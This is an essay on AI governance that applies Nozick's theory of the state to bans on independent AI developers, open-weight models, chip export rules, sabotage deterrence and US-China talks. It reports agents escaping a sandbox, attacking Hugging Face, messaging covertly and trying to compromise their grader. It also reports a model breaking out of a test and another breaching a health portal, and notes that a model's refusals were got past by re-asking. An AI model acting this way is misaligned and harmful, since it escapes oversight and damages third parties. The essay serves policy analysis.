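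A law that set the pace could do that without a cartel, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than one another. The prospects for such a law improved somewhat in November, when Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors was rewriting it to require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build new models. Those requirements would give officials some of the information they would need to enforce a limit, but the rewrite as described there sets no limit.

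Even an American law would not cover developers in other countries. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that Amodei wrote in his essay of slowing China's progress and widening the American lead. The state newspaper China Daily called the plan a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". Chinese developers have little reason to accept limits that other countries designed partly to keep them behind. If they continued at full speed, the American companies would be in the position of the four members facing an outsider, and no American court could make the Chinese developers slow down.

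## Could risky independent AI development be banned with compensation?

A developer that keeps racing while the others slow down is much like Nozick's independent, who keeps punishing people by a method his neighbours fear. Nozick would let the dominant agency stop him if his method is unreliable, provided that its clients compensate him for the disadvantage. A government could similarly forbid independent developers to build or publish the most dangerous AI models, and compensate them with money or access to an approved developer's model.

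### Who the independents would be

Small laboratories, publishers of open-weight models and countries without a frontier developer could all count as independents, but a ban would have a different purpose in each case:

| Independent | Main danger | Who could forbid it | What it would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small laboratory | Its model escapes, or thieves copy it | Its own government | Its research and its chance of catching up |
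| Publisher of open weights | Someone else uses the model for an attack | Its own government | Users and influence |
| Country without a frontier developer | It builds weapons or fails to secure its models | A stronger country, through export controls or threats | Control over technology its ministries and hospitals rely on |

A leading developer has no legal power to close down a rival, so a government would normally have to impose the ban. Because countries have no government above them, a ban by one country on another's AI development would be the closest case to Nozick's state of nature.

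Nozick's agency judges methods of establishing guilt. For AI, it would judge methods of deciding whether a model is safe to train or release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release, in which a developer may publish more of a model the more thoroughly it has shown the model to be safe. To count as reliable, a developer might also have to contain its models during tests, protect them from theft and be able to withdraw them if something goes wrong. But a developer cannot withdraw weights once it has published them, so requiring that ability would ban open weights altogether, regardless of what a model could do or how carefully it was tested.

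### Building a model is not punishing anyone

An independent AI developer differs from Nozick's independent, who punishes people. Punishing someone violates his rights unless he is guilty, so Nozick can require the punisher to establish guilt first. Training a model, however, need not directly affect anyone. A ban would have to rest on Nozick's broader discussion of risky activities, such as an epileptic's driving, which leaves open exactly how much risk is too much.

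Nozick held that an act shouldn't be banned merely because someone might later decide to do wrong. This rule seems to protect publishing an AI model's weights, which is often harmless until a criminal decides to use them. Nozick noticed that the rule would also protect someone who published the plans of banks' alarm systems, and he left that problem unresolved. A laboratory whose AI agents might escape and attack strangers without instructions is a better candidate for a ban, because the harm wouldn't depend on anyone's later decision to do wrong.

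Small developers might also be treated differently because they have less money to pay for any damage they cause. Nozick asks whether people may do something risky if they couldn't compensate those they harmed. Allowing it could leave victims without full compensation, but a ban would stop many people who would never have hurt anyone. A laboratory with $20 million could pay for only 2 percent of a $1 billion accident, while a company earning $20 billion a year could probably pay for all of it. Compulsory insurance would therefore burden small laboratories most. It would do little about the worst accidents, since no company could compensate the people killed by a pandemic.

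### The case for a ban

A ban is most attractive if AI will let small groups make weapons that nobody can defend against. Defenders have to be ready for every kind of attack, because an attacker needs only one that works. Suppose AI makes ten new kinds of attack possible, and defenders have a 95 percent chance of a good enough defence against each, independently of the others. Their chance of being ready for all ten is only about 60 percent.

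Other protections might not be enough. Threats of retaliation work best among a few governments with a lot to lose, and they won't deter someone who is willing to die. Controls on ingredients could help against some biological weapons, but if the ingredients were cheap and common, a government might have to inspect every laboratory in the country. Limiting a few AI models could be less intrusive than that. People could still use supervised models for medicine or engineering, as long as they couldn't run an unrestricted copy themselves.

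Because training costs are falling, the timing of a ban matters. Suppose that a model with some dangerous ability costs $100 million to train this year and half as much each year after that. In ten years it will cost about $100,000, and a government that started by watching a few dozen companies would have to watch anyone who could afford that. Supporters of a ban can reasonably conclude that it should come early, before anyone publishes such a model. But if costs kept falling this way, a ban would probably mostly delay the danger unless surveillance kept growing. A power that could enforce the ban worldwide would be close to Nozick's dominant agency, and nobody could make it pay the compensation it owed.

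A national ban would be easier to impose but would leave much of the problem unaddressed. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so export controls work only if they target the right chokepoints. Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* reports that about 70 percent of the adapted models on Hugging Face now start from Chinese ones. An American ban on publication would not affect these models. It could also hold back American publishers of open-weight models, and Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* describes policies that do this as the greatest potential threat to the country's lead in AI.

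### How closely do open-weight models follow?

The best measurements concern cyberattacks. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap between leading open and closed models at four to seven months. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it matched a model nearly seven months older. Another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again.

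AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare with the best closed models before attackers can get similar abilities without safeguards. Four months may be enough to patch a web browser, but it is very little time to replace old equipment in a hospital or power station.

A joint British and American test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was more reassuring about the hardest attacks. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model never managed to run its own code on the target in 41 tasks based on browser flaws, while the best American models, with their safeguards off, did so in 20 on average. But Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying.

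Attackers already use open models. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that researchers at the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. This is good evidence of misuse, but it doesn't show that defence is hopeless. The simulated networks had no active defenders. AISI also warns that its cyber results can't support conclusions about other abilities, so the case for a ban based on engineered diseases needs separate evidence.

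Developers can also make open models less dangerous. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive abilities of recent models, and that Z.ai warned organisations about flaws before it published GLM-5.3. The founder of one AI safety firm told them that removing attack material from training data was cost-effective but imperfect. If such measures made most open models safe enough, a ban on all open weights would be hard to justify, though someone would still have to check that the measures worked and that users couldn't easily restore the removed abilities.

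### Who attacked Hugging Face?

A ban on independent developers presumes that they are less reliable than the leading developers, but the events of 2026 cast doubt on this. In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. According to Holland & Knight, about 1,200 agents escaped from their sealed environment. About 95 percent of them ran an internal OpenAI research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. Hundreds attacked Hugging Face's infrastructure. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to compromise the system grading them.

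The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself. A ban on independent models could therefore have deprived the victim of tools it needed against a leading developer's agents.

Anthropic also reported that its models had attacked outside websites during the summer, according to Ding and Anderson. Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at the British institute, but it didn't try to breach other companies' websites.

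These few incidents can't establish which developers are most reliable. Leading companies have stronger models and run more tests, so they have more chances to see something go wrong. A small laboratory might never discover what its agents had done. OpenAI could pause its training after the attack, but a developer that has published its model can't stop copies already running elsewhere.

Still, a careful developer with a powerful model may be more dangerous than a careless one with a weak model. Suppose a leading developer's agents escape in one test out of 100 and do $100 million of damage each time. A small laboratory's agents escape in one test out of 20 but do only $10 million of damage each time. The expected damage per test is $1 million for the leading developer and $500,000 for the laboratory.

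Nozick allows people to forbid only procedures much riskier than their own. With a record like that, the leading developer couldn't justify banning the laboratory. It would also be a poor judge, because it might gain the laboratory's customers from a ban. OpenAI's failure doesn't disqualify a government from imposing a ban, but the government would have to hold OpenAI to the same standard.

Nozick's requirement that the agency judge from the best feasible position favours a public institute that gives every developer the same tests. Developers would also need a way to challenge the institute's verdict. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should include the protections American law gives to speech, even though it is unclear whether model weights count as speech. When speech requires a licence, these protections usually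 include clear standards, a prompt decision and court review.

No such court could settle the matter between the United States and China. The state newspaper China Daily called Amodei's plan for a slowdown a "self-serving bid for profit". The analyst Kendra Schaefer says on the Trivium China Podcast that China takes AI risk seriously but rejects the premise that its own progress is the problem. Nozick's dominant agency can impose its own view when two groups distrust each other's procedures, but neither country is strong enough to do that to the other.

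### How much would the compensation be?

Suppose a ban stops a group from building its own model, which would have cost it $3 million a year. An approved developer offers access to a model that would do the same work for $5 million a year. Under the principle of compensation, those who impose the ban owe the group the difference, $2 million a year. They would owe less if the group could comfortably pay part of the difference itself.

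If 200 groups qualified for the full amount, compensation would total $400 million a year. That is about $1.20 per person in the United States, a small cost if the ban prevents even one serious attack.

However, many developers would get no compensation, because a software company with other profitable products is no more disadvantaged by a ban than Nozick's manufacturer with the dangerous process. A country that needs its own model to protect its hospitals has a better claim.

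The people who use open-weight models could lose more in total than those who build them. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI put the cost per task at $15.17 for the closed model Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. An organisation that ran 10,000 such tasks a year would pay $90,500 more with the closed model. Together, 10,000 such organisations would pay an extra $905 million a year, more than twice the bill for the 200 builders.

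Whether the users have a claim to compensation depends on what the ban forbids. If it forbids them to run models they already have, it restricts their own activity, so they can ask for compensation. If it only stops companies from publishing new models, the users lose something they were getting for free, and Nozick's principle doesn't clearly cover that loss.

### What money and access cannot replace

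A group that can build its own model can refuse a supplier's bad offer. If a ban removed that option, the supplier might raise its price from $5 million to $8 million. The compensation would then have to rise from $2 million to $5 million a year, so a fixed payment would leave the group $3 million short. Linking the payment to the price would cover the shortfall, but the group would still have lost its bargaining power over the rest of the contract.

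The market for access to AI models is already concentrated. *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (World Economic Forum, 2026), whose author works for the AI company Reflection, reports that three providers account for roughly 88 percent of American companies' use of AI models through an API, which connects their software to the provider's. Banning independent developers could make these providers harder to replace.

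Lost privacy is also difficult to compensate for. AISI notes that an organisation can run an open-weight model on its own computers and send no data to the developer. A hospital that rents a model has to trust the supplier's promises about its patients' records. An organisation using an open model can also adapt it to its own work, and the developer can't change or retire it without warning. An order like the one that cut off Fable 5 in June 2026 couldn't switch off a model that a customer had already downloaded.

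Microsoft (2026) published an industry letter that supports open weights partly because they give Americans more control over the technology they rely on. Microsoft has a commercial interest, since it hosts open models for customers, but the argument is stronger for countries that can't influence American policy. Still, open weights don't make those countries fully independent. CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that Europe could exchange dependence on closed American models for dependence on open Chinese ones. It could keep the copies it had, but it would still rely on Chinese companies for better models.

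### The nuclear bargain and its AI equivalents

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, offers countries something in return for giving up a dangerous technology. It recognises five nuclear powers, all of which had tested a weapon before 1967. Other members accept inspections and promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, Article IV recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and promises the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge. Article VI commits members to negotiate towards disarmament.

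This is fairer than Nozick's ban in one respect, because countries join by consent and can leave with three months' notice. Consent also limits what the treaty can do. India and Pakistan never joined and built their own weapons, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The five recognised powers still have their arsenals. Countries without frontier AI would have good reason to be wary of a treaty that required them to give up dangerous models at once in return for the leaders' promise to restrain themselves later.

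Sharing nuclear technology is risky because the equipment that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs. Supervised access to an AI model would be easier to control, since the supplier could watch how a country used it and cut the country off. But that control would also make the country dependent on the supplier.

China's draft export rules of October 2026 similarly distinguish between using a model and possessing it. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, reports that foreigners could still use AI services over the internet, but the most advanced models would face export restrictions. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that the rules would extend an existing list, which in recent years has mainly covered technologies that give China leverage over other countries. A restriction can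 therefore reduce a real danger while also increasing the power of the government that imposes it.

Leading developers could instead compensate people with open models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that companies receive antitrust protection for cooperating on security only if they publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. The institute mainly wants to compete with China, but such models could also serve as compensation for a ban, because they would give people some of the privacy and control that rented access can't. The models would have to be capable enough to be useful and safe enough to publish, and the institute concedes that this range may be narrow.

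### Rules for the largest developers

Some American laws and bills, including Illinois's SB 315 and the proposed FRONTIER Act, put burdens on the largest developers rather than the smallest, which is almost the opposite of banning independents. This approach fits the record of 2026 better than a ban would, and the government need not compensate small developers it leaves alone. But if small developers eventually gain the same dangerous abilities as the largest, a law that exempts them will not address the danger they pose.

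The choice of threshold affects how soon that happens. Shivam reports that China's draft would cover models trained with 10²⁶ computing operations, models with at least two trillion parameters, and models in the world's top ten on relevant rankings. A limit on computing becomes weaker as training becomes more efficient. If the computing needed for the same result halved each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years, well below the limit.

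A top-ten ranking keeps up with progress, but it measures how models compare with each other rather than how dangerous they are. It would always cover ten models, even if none were dangerous, and it would drop a dangerous model once ten better ones appeared. A threshold based on what a model can do would be more accurate. Someone would have to test a model to find out whether the law applied, so a public institute could offer small developers a cheap first test and save the expensive tests for models that did worryingly well.

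## Could power settle into territories or a federation instead?

The United States can impose AI rules on a laboratory in Texas, but neither it nor China can impose rules on the other. Nozick allowed for rivals like these. In two of the three outcomes he considered, no agency beats all the others. Either each agency wins the battles near its own base and borders form between them, or evenly matched agencies agree to obey a common court.

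Nozick thinks both outcomes still produce something like a state. He describes the territories as "a group of geographically distinct minimal states" and the federation as "one unified federal judicial system". The first description is easy to accept, since most of the world already looks like that. The second is more controversial because the agencies remain separate firms with separate customers.

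### Where borders come from

Borders form in Nozick's account because an agency's force weakens with distance. If a client of agency B lives close to agency A's headquarters, B will usually lose when it tries to defend him. He can move closer to B or switch to A. Once enough people do either, few clients of different agencies live side by side. Nozick expects about as much conflict at the border as at one between two states.

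Suppose the two headquarters are 100 kilometres apart on a straight road. A has a strength of 100 at its own base and B has 80 at its own. Both lose the same amount of strength for every kilometre they travel, and the border forms where they are equally strong:

| Strength lost per kilometre | Distance of the border from A's base |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60 km |
| 0.5 | 70 km |
| 0.25 | 90 km |
| 0.2 | 100 km, which is B's own base |

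A is 20 units stronger than B when each is at its own base, so B keeps some territory only if A loses more than 20 units of strength on the way to B's base. If distance hardly weakened force, even a slightly stronger agency would win everywhere and become Nozick's single dominant agency.

The border can also move after it forms. Suppose each agency loses one unit of strength per kilometre and A starts 10 units stronger, which puts the border 55 kilometres from A's base. A's territory is then 10 kilometres longer than B's. If each extra kilometre brings in enough fees to add half a unit to A's lead, the lead grows to 15 and the border moves to 57.5 kilometres. The border keeps moving in smaller steps and stops at 60. But if each extra kilometre adds a full unit, the lead grows by 10 at every step until A reaches B's base. So territories last only if distance weakens an agency faster than new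 land strengthens it.

Cowen says that a large number of agencies might at first produce something like the Swiss confederacy rather than a united Europe, but that some of these small governments would then consolidate, as others have throughout history. Europe's states did consolidate after 1500, but eastern Congo and Medellín stayed divided. Large powers also break up. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, mainly because colonies became independent. An empire can shrink when distant land costs more to hold than it brings in.

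### When neither side can win

A common court suits agencies whose clients live among one another and whose battles would be about even. Suppose $10,000 is at stake. An agency that would win 55 percent of its battles prefers a neutral court, where its chances are even, if a battle costs it more than $500. An agency that would win 70 percent prefers the court only if a battle costs it more than $2,000, so agencies of unequal strength will share a court only if fighting is expensive.

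The agencies must also obey the court when they lose. Suppose an agency could save $10,000 now by defying a ruling, but this would destroy the court and make every later dispute cost the agency $1,000 in fighting. Defiance would pay only if the agency expected fewer than ten more disputes. Agencies with clients on the same streets might have ten disputes in a month, while agencies on either side of a quiet border might take decades to have that many. Separate territories therefore reduce the need for a common court but also make it harder to sustain one.

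Nozick mentions that the agencies could agree on rules about which of them has jurisdiction in which cases, instead of using a court. For example, the accused person's agency might always decide the case. This would be simpler to set up, but each agency would have to trust the others to convict their own clients.

### Is a federation one power or many?

In *How Anarcho-Capitalism Would Work*, Rothbard (1975) rejects the charge that private courts and police amount to "smuggling the state back" into society. In Mises Daily, he argues that a unified system doesn't follow from Nozick's premises. Every dispute has two sides and needs only one arbitrator, so different pairs of agencies could use hundreds or thousands of different arbitrators, with no supreme court above them. He says that after the fall of Rome, members of different tribes lived in the same areas under their own laws, and tribal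 courts settled disputes between them peacefully. He also repeats Childs's argument that calling all protective agencies together a monopoly makes no more sense than saying that all farmers together have a monopoly of food.

The comparison with farmers is weak, because two farmers can sell bread in the same town without agreeing on anything, while two agencies have to agree on who wins when their clients quarrel. Cowen therefore counts the bodies that can give a final ruling rather than the firms. Rothbard's better objection is that Nozick predicts nothing about the market if he treats every peaceful agreement between agencies as a merger into one system, because peace then leads to a single system by definition.

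To make it a real question, one can ask whether a member can leave, whether a newcomer can join, and whether any one body can overrule the rest:

| Arrangement | Can a member leave? | Can a newcomer join? | Can one body overrule the rest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate arbitrators for each pair (Rothbard) | Yes, by ending its agreements | Yes, if other agencies will sign agreements with it | No |
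| Common court for two equal agencies (Nozick) | Yes, but the fighting may resume | Only if both agree | No, because the court cannot force either of them |
| Common court for ten equal agencies (Nozick) | Only if the others allow it | Only if the members agree | Yes, if most members enforce its rulings |
| Network that excludes outsiders (Cowen) | Yes, but it loses most of its customers | Only if the members agree | Yes, if the members act together |

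A court with no police of its own relies on its members to carry out its rulings, so the number of members makes a large difference. If there are two equal members and one defies the court, only the other can enforce the ruling, and it has no better than an even chance of succeeding. If there are ten, the other nine can easily defeat the one. So Rothbard is right about two agencies, which remain two powers even if they share a judge. Nozick's description fits ten agencies much better, as long as the nine are willing to act.

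The European Union shows how the tests can give different answers. Britain left it in 2020, and a new country can join only if every existing member agrees. Its Court of Justice has the last word on European law, so by Cowen's count there is one final judge. But the court has no soldiers and depends on national governments to obey it, so few people would say it dominates France in Nozick's sense.

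Rothbard's market might not pass the third test as clearly as he thinks. He expects all the courts to agree on a basic legal code that forbids attacks on people and property, and he regards any agency that breaks it as an outlaw, but someone has to decide which agencies have broken it. There are still many powers if each agency decides for itself whom to shun, but if they all act on one verdict, they have a common judge whom customers could not escape by switching agencies.

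### Which parts of AI have a location?

AI depends on chips and electricity, and governments can control both within their borders. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that few companies can make the chips that run the best models, and that most of the computing power for AI is in large data centres. A government can send police to stop a data centre on its own territory, but it would need spies, hackers or missiles to stop one on a rival's territory.

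Software and cyberattacks, by contrast, lose almost no strength with distance, because a hacker can attack a computer on another continent almost as easily as one next door. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Australia found an OpenAI agent had broken into a government portal for health data. If power depended only on cyberattacks, a small lead would be enough to win everywhere.

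But a country that lost a contest between hackers would still have its police and army, and it could disconnect some of its networks. The borders between AI powers therefore depend mostly on conventional force and control of hardware. They would be less secure if armies came to rely on networks that a better AI model could disable.

### A border drawn around companies

The United States uses its position in the chip supply to limit other countries' AI. Its export rules restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centres outside China, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. The Commerce Department had advised that its controls did not cover the sale of computing power, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

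A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company based in China or another listed country more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner later rents them to such a company. Suppliers also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States and the supplier reports the sale.

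This border follows companies rather than land, so a Chinese company faces the same limit in Brazil as in Malaysia, much as Rothbard's tribesmen took their own law with them. But the tribes in his example settled their differences by agreement, while Brazil and Malaysia have no vote on the American rule. The Commerce Department says it may impose measures such as import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. A country can leave this arrangement only by giving up American chips, and the American government can overrule other governments on who uses them. By these tests the arrangement looks more like a dominant agency than a federation, although it governs only one kind of product.

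The rule leaves some room for evasion. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule adds together the chips in linked data centres, which are those that share computing resources or work. A Chinese company that rented 700 chips in each of ten unconnected data centres would have 7,000 chips and apparently stay under the limit at each. It couldn't use them all for one training run without linking the data centres, but it could use them for many smaller jobs. The rule should therefore do more to stop a company from training a very large model than to stop it from serving customers with one it already has.

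China can escape American control altogether if it learns to make equally good chips. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s, the best chips they could buy with a licence, because they wanted to build their own. He thought they were probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If he is right, the controls help to preserve an American lead, but if China catches up sooner, they will have encouraged it to build a second supply of chips that Washington can't cut off. Other countries could then choose between two suppliers, much as people in Nozick's second outcome choose between two headquarters.

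### Would rivals sabotage a bid for dominance?

Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They doubt that any country could get far enough ahead to dominate the rest, because its rivals would sabotage the attempt. Rivals would be in danger whether the leading country kept control of a vastly superior AI or lost control of it. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

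A worried government would start by spying on the project. It might then use hackers or insiders to secretly spoil the model's training. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, or as a last resort bomb the building. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leader couldn't prevent all this. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build and raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders could still sabotage it.

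In Nozick's battles, the weaker agency loses and its clients leave, but here the weaker country only has to break something fragile, which is much easier than winning a war. Two countries could therefore stay independent even if one was stronger and distance gave them little protection. To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues advise governments to leave their data centres exposed, make clear how they would respond to a threat, and build the largest sites far from cities.

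The argument depends on the rival noticing the leader's project in time to sabotage it. Suppose the rival's spies need three months to confirm that the project is dangerous. If the leader's AI doubles in ability every four months, it will be about 1.7 times as able by then. If it doubles every two weeks, it will be about 90 times as able, and may be very good at finding spies and stopping hackers. Sabotage is therefore least reliable when AI improves quickly, which is also when one country is most likely to become dominant.

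Secrecy also weakens sabotage as a deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training often goes wrong by itself, which gives saboteurs cover. But a government that blames a failed training run on a software error has no reason to fear another attack. Hidden sabotage can delay a project, but to deter one, the saboteur must let the victim know, or at least suspect, what happened, and so risk retaliation.

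Success could also make the saboteur the next target. If China disabled the leading American project, a Chinese project might become the most advanced in the world, and the United States would have the same reason to attack it. The two countries might hold each other back this way for years, but both would probably prefer to limit their projects by agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the standoff to give governments a reason to accept inspections.

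Inspections would also reduce false alarms. By their account, a country should expect to lose a project if any rival considers it too dangerous. Suppose that five countries are watching, and each has an independent 5 percent chance a year of mistaking an ordinary data centre for a bid for dominance. The chance that at least one will do so is about 23 percent a year, compared with 5 percent if only one country were watching. A world of many AI powers may therefore be harder to dominate but also more prone to needless attacks.

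The threat of sabotage is most credible between a few governments that develop AI fairly slowly in large, visible data centres. The United States and China fit this description reasonably well in 2026, but falling training costs could make dangerous projects smaller and easier to hide.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments agreed at a summit in May 2026 to start talks on AI. They had cooperated little since 2024, when Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that people must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) cites China's commerce ministry as saying that the first session took place during trade talks in September. After Xi visited Washington later that month, both sides announced a continuing dialogue,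 with the next round planned for November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

The channel could be useful if, for example, an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital by accident. China might take this for a deliberate attack, so the American government would have reason to explain quickly. But a government that had attacked on purpose could tell the same story. China would want evidence, such as records of what the agents did, which the company might not want to share with a foreign government.

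Both countries would also need to find out about accidents in time to report them. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree which incidents were serious enough to pass on. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that on 17 November it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

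Donald Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, the day the new chip rule took effect. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation without a person's involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. A commander could satisfy the promise by having an officer approve whatever the machine recommended.

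The dialogue between the United States and China is closer to an arrangement between two neighbouring territories that want to avoid a war over a border accident than to Nozick's common court. Either country can leave by ceasing to answer messages, and no body can overrule either of them. Other countries have no place in it, although China also wants the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

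At the start of December 2026, neither government appeared to have announced that the November round had taken place. Trump and Xi expected to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami, and their trade truce was due to end on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thought the September summit's modest results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allowed.

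### Could they accept each other's safety tests?

Bessent also expects the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Accepting each other's test results would go much further. The American government would let a Chinese model into the country because Chinese officials had tested it, and China would do the same for American models. Such an arrangement would resemble Nozick's alternative to a common court, in which the agencies agree on who has jurisdiction over what.

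If the United States and China accepted each other's test results, companies would avoid a second set of tests, but there would also be one less chance to catch a dangerous model. Suppose that American testers miss one dangerous model in ten and Chinese testers miss one in five. If both test every model and their mistakes are unrelated, only one dangerous model in 50 gets past them. If each country tests only its own models and accepts the other's verdict on the rest, one in ten dangerous American models and one in five dangerous Chinese models get through. Each government might also be tempted to go easy on its own companies, and the other would have trouble proving it.

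The two countries are also unequally placed to check each other's models. British and American testers could examine the Chinese model Kimi K3 without relying on its developer's word. Chinese testers can't do the same with an American model that its developer keeps private, so they would need access that the US government is reluctant to give.

As a smaller step, both countries could run the same published tests on models that anyone can download and compare their scores. If the scores differed, each country could repeat the other's test and look for the reason. Neither would have to trust the other's officials to do this, and both might learn whether such trust would ever be safe.
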